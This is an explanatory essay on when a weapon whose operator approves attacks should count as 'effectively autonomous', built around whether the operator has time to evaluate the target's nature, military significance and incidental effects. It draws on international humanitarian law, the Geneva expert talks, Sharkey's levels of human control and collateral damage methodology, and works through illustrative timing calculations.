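# When a weapon counts as "effectively autonomous": the test of whether its operator has time to evaluate the target

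## Weapons that select targets, and the people who operate them

Most definitions call a weapon autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Landmines fit that description, and so do some of the guns that protect warships from missiles. Many other weapons let an operator approve, refuse or stop an attack. How much control this gives the operator depends partly on time, and one proposal is to treat a weapon as "effectively autonomous" when its operator has too little time to evaluate the target.

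Suppose software marks a vehicle on an operator's screen as an enemy rocket launcher, and a counter beside it runs down from twenty seconds. The operator looks at the picture and the label and presses "approve" with sixteen seconds left, and a missile hits the vehicle. There are good arguments both that the operator made the decision and that the machine did. The missile would not have been fired without the operator's approval, and if the vehicle turns out to have been a school bus, investigators will want to question the operator or the operator's commander. But the machine found the vehicle, classified it and picked it out from everything else on the road, and in four seconds the operator could do little more than agree. To get further, we need to know how the software came to mark that vehicle.

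### How a weapon recognises a target

Richard Moyes, in a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, sorted weapons by what the commander has to specify. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, a person decides to apply force at a certain place and time because the intended target is there. With a mine or a torpedo that homes on sound, the person specifies a kind of thing, and the place and time of the strike depend on when something of that kind comes within range of the sensors. The sensors produce data about the surroundings, a mechanism or computer compares the data with a stored set of conditions, called the target profile, and the weapon applies force if the data meet them.

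A profile can be very crude. In a typical anti-personnel mine, it is a spring that gives way under more than about 10 kilograms. The mine is designed for soldiers, but most children and sheep are also heavy enough to set it off. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a tighter profile because fewer things that heavy will pass over it. Other weapons use profiles based on the heat signature of an armoured vehicle or the radar signature of an incoming missile. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Sari (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a flying weapon that can circle over an area until it finds something to strike. Once its crew has launched it into a chosen area, the Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without anybody confirming it.

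The profile and the intended target never match exactly. Moyes pointed out that a very narrow profile will miss real targets whose sensor readings fall slightly outside it, while a wide one will include things nobody meant to hit. If a weapon reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general, civilian cars fit its profile, and a commander who uses it on a road with both military and civilian traffic needs to know that.

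Another difficulty is that a profile describes how a target appears to a sensor, but usually not its military significance, meaning what destroying it would contribute to the military effort at that moment. Better sensors would not solve this. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. After that use ends, the vehicle still has the same shape and gives off the same heat. A match with the profile also doesn't show who is standing next to the vehicle.

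Diplomats and lawyers usually divide what such a weapon does into three functions. Identifying a target means establishing what a detected thing is, for instance that a signal comes from a hostile radar. Selecting it means choosing it, from everything present, as the thing to attack. Engaging it means applying force.

"Select" is the most troublesome of these terms. Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves, and in NATO doctrine it is a long process of filtering rather than a single choice. Staff nominate candidates, check the intelligence, review whether each candidate is a lawful target and rank those that pass. The crew that attacks must still confirm that the object in front of it is the listed target. When a target appears during an operation, people apply the same kinds of criteria more quickly and less formally. A weapon such as the Harpy takes over only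 at the end of this process, finding a particular radar after humans have chosen hostile radars as the category of target.

That division of labour matters more than the hardware. An anti-radiation missile also homes on radar emissions, but when a pilot fires it at a particular radar that planners have already picked out, the missile only steers and does not select a target. One weapon can therefore count as autonomous while another with a rather similar seeker does not. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that states have argued at length about where to draw the line. India, Japan and Singapore want a weapon to count as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states answer that selecting already includes identifying, and that listing "identify" separately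 could make the category too narrow. Bruun and her colleagues think this dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about which weapons a future agreement should leave unregulated.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the operator's remaining role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while the operator watches and can halt it. The veto window is the period in which the operator can still do so. With a human out of the loop, the operator has no further role after activation. United States policy distinguishes weapons along the same lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

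The quickest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. The attack doesn't happen if the operator is in the loop, but it goes ahead if the operator is on the loop. The invented case left unclear what happens when the countdown reaches zero. If the software then abandons the target, the operator is in the loop. If it launches the missile, the operator is on the loop, and pressing "approve" early only makes the launch happen sixteen seconds sooner.

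Supervision does not by itself stop a weapon from being autonomous. The ICRC counts the close-in guns that defend ships as autonomous, although their crews can cancel an attack, and it reports that human operators supervise almost all present autonomous weapons in real time. Conversely, a fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, sometimes for a long way, but still counts as "in the loop" because a human chose its target.

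The same weapon can also need a human decision to attack in one mode but not in another. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the Patriot detects and selects an incoming target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target without waiting for the operator.

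The terms describe who has to act for an attack to happen, but not what the operator knows or how long the operator has to think. Someone who watches a building for six hours before approving a strike is in the loop, and so is someone who presses "approve" after four seconds.

### Weapons and decision-support systems

The software in the invented case might be an AI decision-support system rather than a weapon. Such a system proposes or ranks targets, or otherwise supplies information for a decision, but applies no force itself. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses image recognition to mark objects in drone video and satellite pictures for human analysts. The Israeli system Habsora reportedly compares telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sari distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons because at least one layer of human decision always lies between their output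 and any use of force.

Blanchard and Bruun contrast autonomous weapons with decision-support systems by how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack that civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. That person serves as a safeguard, but only to the extent that they are able to doubt the output.

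Speed and automation bias both weaken an operator's ability to evaluate a target. Armed forces want these systems in large part because they speed up decisions, but faster decisions leave less opportunity to find out more about a target before the attack. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. At worst, Blanchard and Bruun write, the operator passively approves whatever the system recommends, and forces are then using a support tool as a de facto autonomous weapon. In some experimental programmes, engineers have also brought support tools closer to autonomous weapons by connecting decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically for the operator.

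This account of how the distinction can fail is persuasive. In practice, nominal oversight is easy to recognise when an operator approves every proposal within a second or two, but it is much harder to tell where nominal oversight begins. The terms "in the loop" and "decision support" do not help, because both remain correct however little the operator contributes.

### What the law asks, and why the label matters

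Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bear on what the operator ought to be doing in those seconds.

- **Distinction:** parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and not at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack whose expected incidental effects, meaning harm to civilians and civilian objects, would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
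- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check the target and keep civilian harm down, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The duties fall on people, not machines. The ICRC concludes that before activating an autonomous weapon, the user must judge the lawfulness of every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Sari disagrees in part, and argues that the duty to verify the target cannot end at activation, because nobody knows then which object the weapon will attack. Keeping a human in the loop to approve each attack avoids much of this difficulty, because the operator has an actual vehicle on the screen to judge, at a known place and time. This advantage depends on the operator having the chance to make that judgment.

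Whether anyone has to secure that chance depends heavily on how the system is classified. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) has led the work. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its December working draft, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The ICRC (2026), in a working paper for the group's final session, called this characterization the foundation for all the provisions that follow it. The draft would prohibit such systems where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. For the rest, it would have states restrict the targets, area and duration of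 use, train operators and make sure that someone can switch the systems off in time.

A human role, even a minimal one, can therefore take a system outside the rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. If an operator had to press an "approve" button before such a weapon fired, it would no longer select and engage targets without human intervention, which is how the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon, so the ban would not cover it. The ordinary law of armed conflict would still apply to every attack, but the additional protection of the ban would be lost.

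The group adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September 2026. The text is non-binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it kept a characterization but lost its references to predictability and reliability after objections from states including Russia and the United States. Shortly before adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A Patriot would presumably count even while its crew runs it manually, because it can fire by itself. A system that cannot fire without a button press would presumably not count, and the chair's explanation sets no minimum for how much thought the operator must give before pressing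 the button.

These questions are still open. In November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

National procedures also depend on how a system is classified. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires senior officials to approve the weapons it covers before formal development and again before fielding. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it excludes software that only advises. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new weapon. Blanchard and Bruun consider it much less clear that this duty extends to decision-support systems, although the ICRC has argued that it does when the software forms part of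 a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. The experts' December draft includes a duty to mitigate automation bias, but only for lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it would not cover an operator approving targets that a decision-support system has proposed.

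## What the "effectively autonomous" test says

Under the "effectively autonomous" test, or time test, a weapon counts as effectively autonomous, even if its operator approves the attack, when the operator lacks the time to evaluate the target's identity, its military significance, and the attack's likely incidental effects. An operator who can finish only two of these evaluations before the chance to decide runs out has too little time.

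Read literally, the test covers too much. A soldier who turns a corner, sees a rifle and fires within a second also has no time for the three evaluations, but nobody would call the soldier's gun autonomous. The test needs the unstated condition that the machine has picked out the target. The shortage of time then matters because the operator cannot check the machine's choice.

### Where the idea comes from

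The idea goes back to the first campaigns against "killer robots". *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The term covered weapons with a human out of the loop, as well as weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the weapons are "effectively out-of-the-loop". A footnote cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought they should have a human override. He held that such oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

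Human Rights Watch did not say how limited the supervision had to be, and it did not treat a shortage of time as sufficient. The same report describes Israel's Iron Dome, whose operator must decide almost instantly whether to fire at an incoming rocket, but classes it as "automatic" rather than fully autonomous because such defences run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) confirmed that the proposed ban would not cover them. So a weapon with a hurried operator was "fully autonomous" only if it also worked in open, unpredictable surroundings. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) described autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. That description depends on what triggers the attack, regardless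 of how well anyone supervises it.

The closest precursor to the time test is in the United Nations *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). Christof Heyns, the rapporteur, observed that a supervisor may have little real power to override a robot, because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may be unable in practice to see the information behind the decision. In such cases, he wrote, humans are de facto out of the loop and the machines "effectively constitute LARs" (lethal autonomous robotics).

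Heyns here infers what the machine is from what its supervisor can do, as the time test does. But only one of his two reasons concerns time. On his account, an operator who had an hour but couldn't find out why the software had marked a vehicle would also be out of the loop. He didn't list what a supervisor would need the time for.

### Sharkey's levels and conditions

That list comes from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group formed to promote a ban. *Losing control of our humanity* (Sharkey and Brehm, 2014) already required enough time to deliberate on the target, its significance and the likely effects of the attack. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which Sharkey wrote for ICRAC in 2018, explained the requirement by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast, suppresses doubt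 and builds a story from whatever is in view, so people loading muckrakes onto a truck may look like people loading rifles. Deliberative reasoning can correct such a mistake, but it takes attention and memory, and pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it.

Sharkey divides the control of weapons into five levels, adapted from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
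|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates; a ranked list is risky because people tend to take the top entry |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable, because it creates automation bias |
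| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has restricted time to veto the attack | Unacceptable, because it leaves no room for doubt and the attack goes ahead by default |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable, because the weapon is autonomous in selecting targets and applying force |

Sharkey's objection to level 4 is partly legal. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian, but an operator who is still in doubt when the time to veto an attack runs out has in effect allowed it. He also attributes the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq to demands for a fast veto. Still, he describes only level 5 as autonomous and considers level 4 bad human control.

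Time does not explain all of Sharkey's verdicts either. He rejects level 3 because of experiments on automation bias, and he makes no exception for operators with plenty of time. The time test is more lenient here, since an operator who has ten minutes to check one vehicle proposed as a target may well pass. The test can be harsher at level 2. If a program lists forty targets and the human has a minute to choose among them, Sharkey would say that the human had not deliberated, whereas under the time test the weapon would be effectively autonomous.

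The guide ends with five conditions for meaningful human control, the standard that a human must exercise informed and effective control over attacks. A commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the target area and its context when initiating a specific attack;
2. be able to perceive and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that has ceased to be legitimate;
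3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have sufficient time to deliberate on the nature of the targets, their significance (whether an attack is necessary and appropriate), and the likely incidental and possible accidental effects;
5. have a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

The time test takes the fourth condition from this list and makes it the definition of an "effectively autonomous" weapon. In Sharkey's scheme, an attack lacks meaningful human control if the operator has too little time, but this doesn't determine how the weapon is classified. He seems to have wanted to move away from the vocabulary of autonomy, since in *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) presented his classification as a way to recast talk of "autonomy" and "semi-autonomy" as levels of supervisory control.

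### From inadequate control to autonomy

Under the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, the step from "the control is inadequate" to "the weapon is in effect autonomous" makes a difference only at levels 2 and 3, where no attack happens until a human chooses or approves a target. That definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood 2026) takes as the model of the standard view, expressly includes supervised weapons that can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override them. A weapon that gives its operator time to veto an attack is therefore already autonomous, whether that time is half a second or an hour. Human Rights Watch needed the word "effectively" because it had put weapons with a human on the loop in a separate class.

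The main argument for the step is that the software selects the target when the operator has no time to evaluate it. In the earlier example, the operator approves a strike on a supposed rocket launcher after four seconds. If nobody could evaluate the vehicle in that time, the attack rests only on the software's classification. If a timer pressed "approve" after four seconds instead, the missile would hit the same vehicle. People worry about autonomous weapons because a machine's match with a profile leads straight to an attack, as it does here.

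Other writers have noticed that a human can have a role in a weapon's operation without controlling it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes an imaginary "Weapon B", whose operator has very little time to veto its attacks. The paper asks whether a human controls such a weapon at all, and argues that the conditions under which the operator can actually override it need to be spelled out. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence, concludes that human control has become effectively meaningless in some situations. Both support the premise that a human role can be nominal, but neither alone implies that the weapon is autonomous.

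The test would also stop manufacturers from escaping the rules on autonomous weapons just by adding an "approve" button, because a weapon's classification would depend on whether the operator had time to use the button sensibly.

One objection to calling such weapons autonomous is that the problem can be solved without a new definition. A treaty could forbid attacks under levels 3 and 4, as Sharkey would like, without calling the weapons autonomous. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, takes this more modest approach and treats time as one of three factors, along with geography and discernment, in deciding whether a proposed system meets the standard of meaningful human control. Control can then be judged poor for reasons other than haste.

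A further objection follows from Lundgren and Wood's argument that a basic definition should not prejudge later debates. Their example is the view that a weapon is autonomous only if it learns while in operation. Armed forces almost certainly could not test such a weapon well enough to field it lawfully, so anyone who accepts that definition has already condemned autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood do not discuss the time test, but it has something of the same fault, because an "effectively autonomous" weapon is by definition one whose operator could not do the evaluations.

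This fault is real but limited, because calling a weapon "effectively autonomous" doesn't settle whether a given attack is wrong. A crew that fires at a missile heading for its ship may be right to do so even if it has no time to evaluate anything.

The hardest objection to answer is that an operator without enough time can refuse. At level 3 nothing happens unless somebody presses the button, so a weapon whose operator refuses every doubtful target never attacks by itself. On this view, the person in the four-second case was wrong to approve an attack without knowing enough, and calling the weapon autonomous gives that person an excuse. Defenders of the test can reply that armed forces do not buy such systems to have operators refuse most of the proposed targets. That is probably true, but it shows that commanders share the blame, not that the machine acted alone. The time test describes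 well what happens when people approve targets they cannot check, but it should not be used to decide who is responsible.

### Three kinds of time

The test comes down to a comparison. An engagement fails it when

A < R, where R = (N + S + E) − B − P.

The available time (A) runs from the moment the system shows the operator a possible target to the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome. The required time (R) is how long a competent operator needs to make the evaluations in the case at hand. It equals the time needed to evaluate the target's nature (N), its military significance (S) and the incidental effects (E), minus the time saved by work that people validly did beforehand (B) and by a team working in parallel (P).

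"Validly" matters because of Sharkey's condition about changes since the planning. A map of a street's buildings made last week still saves time today, unlike a count of the people there. *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) makes a related point by treating autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how far humans direct, monitor and control a weapon. Strong direction in advance reduces the need for monitoring and control. If planners have fixed the target, timing and method of attack, and nothing relevant has changed, B covers nearly the whole sum and the operator needs hardly any time.

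The Pentagon's directive, as Sari notes, defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but other people may do part of the evaluation. When two people work in parallel, they save only the time during which their work overlaps, minus the time it takes to pass on the result, so a second person does not simply halve the required time.

Here is the rocket-launcher case again, with invented numbers. The vehicle is in a town. Starting from nothing, a competent operator would need 40 seconds to establish what it is, 20 seconds to judge its military significance and 60 seconds to estimate the incidental effects, or 120 seconds in all. That morning, staff worked out why launchers in this district matter, which saves 15 seconds, and mapped the nearby buildings, which saves 25. A second analyst spends 35 seconds counting the people near the vehicle while the operator examines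 it, and then needs 5 seconds to report, so the team saves 30. This gives

R = (40 + 20 + 60) − 40 − 30 = 50 seconds.

The countdown gives the operator 20 seconds, so the engagement fails by 30.

This calculation doesn't include the four seconds that the operator spent before pressing "approve". Those seconds are the time taken, and confusing them with the time available can change the verdict. Suppose that the countdown had been 90 seconds and the operator had still approved after four. The engagement would pass, because the operator had 90 seconds and needed 50, but an investigator who looked only at the four seconds would call the weapon effectively autonomous. The fault would lie with the operator's care or training, or with misplaced trust in the software, and a longer countdown would not have helped. With a 20-second countdown, the engagement fails even if the operator conscientiously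 studies the picture for all 20 seconds, because the operator still needs 50.

It is also a mistake to assume that a fixed amount of available time is always enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that short decision windows help turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and recommends that the US Congress require a minimum window of a few seconds. It says this would also make semi-autonomous operation the default. The proposal resembles the time test, but it sets a minimum for the available time without considering the required time. The 20 seconds in the invented case would easily meet that minimum.

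An operator has less time to evaluate each target when handling several at once. Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether an operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the Pentagon's directive requires. If all twelve present a target at once, each with a 90-second window and each needing 50 seconds of work, the operator has time to evaluate only one, even though every engagement seems to pass the test when considered separately.

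The formula handles missing information less well. If the operator sees a label but no picture, looking at the label for longer doesn't help, so the required time has to include the time it takes to get a picture. If the operator has no way to get one, the required time is unlimited, and the engagement fails the test however long the countdown is. The formula can therefore cover Heyns's supervisor, who has no access to the machine's information, but only by treating a lack of evidence as a lack of time.

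### A use, not a design

The time the operator needs and the time available both depend on the circumstances of the attack, so the test classifies a particular use of a weapon, not its design. Suppose that the day before the 20-second case, the same system found a launcher crossing an empty plain. With no other traffic and nobody nearby, the operator needed only 40 seconds to evaluate the target, and the launcher would stay in the open for 60. The earlier engagement passes the test and the 20-second case fails it, even though the hardware and software are the same.

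This differs from the approach that the chair of the Geneva talks described, in which a weapon's status depends on what it can do and so doesn't change from day to day. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out a problem with fixed labels: a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. It proposes judging systems by how they behave. Its criteria would bring a system under stricter oversight if it depends on machine learning that poses particular risks, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight. Nobody needs to time an operator to apply these criteria, but they do not distinguish software whose users have a day to check its advice from software whose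 users have seconds.

An obvious objection is that the test applies to particular uses of a weapon, so it doesn't help with the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Reviewers have the weapon, its manual and some test results, but they don't know where it will be used, what the target will be or how long the operator will have to evaluate that target. They can't approve or reject a weapon on the finding that it is effectively autonomous in some uses.

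Reviews already have to consider intended use. The protocol requires a state to determine whether using a weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, which reviewers cannot do without imagining those circumstances. The Pentagon's 2012 directive similarly required senior approval for weapons "intended to be used in a manner" outside its standard policies, as Human Rights Watch reported. Those policies allowed supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but not for selecting humans as targets, so the same gun could need senior approval for one use but not another.

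The law on indiscriminate attacks also covers both use and design. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that the protocol prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and separately prohibits attacks with means that cannot be directed at one. A soldier can break the first rule even with an accurate rifle, while the second concerns what the weapon can do.

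A weapons review could apply the time test to both a weapon's roles and its design. Reviewers would estimate how long operators need to evaluate a target in each intended role, compare that with the time the system leaves them, and approve only the roles in which they have enough. If operators would not have enough time in any realistic role, reviewers could fault the design itself. Sharkey and Brehm argued for something similar in 2014, saying that states should explain in their weapons reviews how they ensure that human control is real.

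The reply is reasonable but limited, because it depends on how well reviewers can predict the conditions of use. They can do this fairly well for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, but much less well for a loitering munition that a government may send to any battlefield. Sharkey doubted in 2016 that states could guarantee the quality of their reviews of autonomous weapons, which he considered less predictable than other weapons. Reviewers would also need a realistic estimate of the time an operator needs, which depends on what exactly the operator has to evaluate.

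## What an operator must evaluate, and how long it takes

The three evaluations in the time test follow duties that the law of armed conflict already places on attackers. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I defines which objects they may attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions they must take. Neither article specifies how long the evaluations should take. Staff may study an enemy's air defences for months before an attack, while a crew that comes across a lorry full of rockets may have a few minutes to evaluate it.

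### The target's nature

An object is a military objective under Article 52(2) only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

How long the first condition takes to check depends largely on the kind of contribution. A tank is military by nature, so one clear picture may be enough. The ICRC's examples of the other kinds are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel that temporarily houses troops. An operator can recognise a hotel quickly but may need days of observation to find out who is sleeping there. With people, the answer can even depend on motive. Two thefts of weapons from an army base can look the same from the air, but a civilian who steals to help the other side is taking a direct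 part in hostilities and loses protection while doing so, whereas one who steals for personal gain remains protected.

Sari divides the duty to verify the target, which Article 57 contains, into four elements:

1. gathering information about the object and its surroundings;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. legal characterization, which means deciding whether an object with these features is a lawful target;
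4. individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the information describes.

In the rocket-launcher case, the operator has a picture, a label and perhaps an intercepted radio message. To assess their reliability, the operator must ask how often the software mislabels vehicles at that distance and whether the message is from today. Legal characterization is quick if the vehicle really is a launcher. But as Sari points out, a decision that rocket launchers in general are military objectives doesn't establish whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. The duty concerns the particular vehicle, so the operator still has to individuate it.

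Operators can easily neglect the second element, even when they have plenty of time. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was about to carry out a suicide attack. The strike cell told the officer in charge that it was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general partly blamed confirmation bias. Eight hours would satisfy almost any version of the time test, so passing the test does not guarantee a sound evaluation.

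Armies also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol says even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information. According to Sari, Norway's manual requires only that the target be more likely lawful than not, while the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do. If so, two operators looking at the same picture may need different amounts of time to evaluate the target.

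What is "feasible" under Article 57 depends partly on the time available, so an operator with two seconds might comply by checking for two seconds. If required time were defined this way, no engagement could fail the test. The required time therefore has to depend on how certain the operator needs to be, regardless of the time available. The ICRC makes the related legal point that when an autonomous weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, its speed doesn't excuse the attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon.

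### Military significance

In the time test, "military significance" means the second condition in Article 52(2), a definite military advantage. The ICRC describes the definition of a military objective as time-bound. If destroying an object does not yet offer a definite advantage, or no longer does, the object is not a military objective and attacking it is unlawful. For example, destroying a bridge may offer a definite advantage an hour before an enemy column reaches it, but not after the column has turned back.

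An operator can rarely judge this from a screen, because it depends on where the enemy is going and what the operator's own side is planning. Headquarters usually knows both better than the operator does, so preparation can save a lot of time. An operator who starts without any briefing may be unable to reach a judgment at all.

The military advantage can also depend on other attacks. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should assess it for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this within limits, and gives the example of loitering weapons launched against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself but open a route for aircraft. If commanders cancel the air raid, much of the reason for striking the radar disappears, but the operator will know this only if someone tells them.

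The third evaluation also depends on military significance, because attackers have to weigh incidental harm against it. An operator who misjudges it can therefore mistake an unlawful target for a lawful one and an excessive attack for a proportionate one.

### Incidental effects

Under the proportionality rule, only a "concrete and direct" military advantage can justify incidental effects, which excludes speculative gains. As Sari explains, an operator can weigh harm against advantage only after verifying the target, because the expected harm depends on what the target is and where it is. A second analyst can count the people near a vehicle while the operator is still identifying it, but neither can finish the evaluation until the operator has identified the vehicle.

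Armed forces support this judgment with a collateral damage estimate. The American method, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out the policy, has five levels of increasing detail, and NATO has adopted it too. In outline, the work goes like this:

1. An analyst establishes exactly where the target is and checks the surroundings against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites.
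2. The analyst works out how far the effects of the proposed weapon would reach and looks for civilian objects within that area.
3. If there are any, the analyst tries a different munition, fuse or angle of attack, to see whether the attack could still succeed with less damage.
4. If people remain at risk, the analyst estimates how many. Population density tables give typical numbers for different activities, and recent observation can correct them.
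5. The commander uses the result to judge whether the expected harm is excessive, or passes the decision to someone more senior.

Suppose a 200-square-metre bakery stands next to the target, and the table gives four people per 100 square metres during working hours. The estimate is eight people, even if a queue has formed outside because bread is scarce.

Software does much of the arithmetic, so most of the time goes into finding out what the buildings are and who is in them. The estimate covers only direct effects around the target, but an attack on a power station may kill patients in a hospital several kilometres away, and attackers must take reasonably foreseeable harm of that kind into account. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents the method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. That seems right, because estimating the number of casualties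 does not settle whether that number is excessive.

An estimate can also become outdated very late in an attack. In 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in Serbia that planners had approved as a military objective, and the crew noticed a passenger train crossing it only after releasing the weapon.

### Planned and unplanned targets

The time that these evaluations take in practice depends on whether the target is on a list before the operation begins. NATO calls the planned process deliberate targeting. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes it on the basis of doctrine, training courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. It has six phases:

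1. The commander sets objectives.
2. Staff develop and prioritise targets.
3. Staff match weapons to the targets and estimate collateral damage.
4. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Analysts assess the results.

The second phase can be very slow because it draws on target system analysis, which Ekelhof says can take many months and should preferably begin in peacetime. This analysis studies how the parts of something like an air-defence network or an oil industry depend on each other. Striking an oil refinery at the wrong point might start a fire that endangers the population and permanently destroys the plant, so planners may need advice from people who understand refineries. In validation, staff then ask whether the target is lawful, what the collateral damage might be, and what would happen if nobody attacked it.

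According to Sari, validation may come days, weeks or even longer before the attack, and it deals with the target as described in the file. The crew must therefore still make a positive identification, by sight or electronic means, just before attacking. After months of earlier work, this remaining task can be fairly small.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff did not find or select in time for the planned process. Some are unexpected, while others are known targets that nobody could locate earlier. The crew and its headquarters find the target, fix its position, track it, obtain approval, attack and assess the result. The approval step combines the legal check, the collateral damage estimate and the commander's decision, often within a single team and in minutes rather than days. According to American doctrine, staff may not be able to describe these targets in as much detail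 as planned ones.

The team can still use maps, no-strike lists and rules of engagement prepared earlier. But it has to do most of the work on the particular target between finding it and losing it, so it is much more likely to run short of time than with a planned target. Ekelhof warns that a NATO force that began a war with few prepared targets might run out of them within days or weeks. After that, most of its attacks would have to be dynamic.

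### How much can be done before launch

If earlier work is still valid, the time test subtracts the time it saves from the time needed to evaluate the target. It is hard to say when earlier work is still valid, particularly if nobody knows yet which object the weapon will find.

Suppose that at nine o'clock a drone crew surveys a valley and sees enemy tanks, some abandoned farmhouses and no civilians. At ten, an operator sends in a loitering munition to look for tanks. When it finds one, it transmits a picture, and the operator has 20 seconds to approve the attack before the tank disappears into a wood. Without the survey, the operator would need 90 seconds:

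| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the object is a tank | 10 |
| Establish which side it belongs to | 20 |
| Judge what destroying it would contribute | 10 |
| Locate nearby buildings | 15 |
| Look for people | 20 |
| Weigh the expected harm against the advantage | 15 |

The farmhouses will be in the same place an hour later, and we assume that the tanks still matter and that no friendly tanks have arrived. If soldiers have closed the only road into the valley, no new civilians will have arrived either. The survey then saves 80 seconds, and the operator needs only ten to confirm that the object is a tank. If the road is open, a family may have driven in at half past nine, so the operator has to look for people and weigh the harm again. The operator then needs 45 seconds in total, more than twice the time available.

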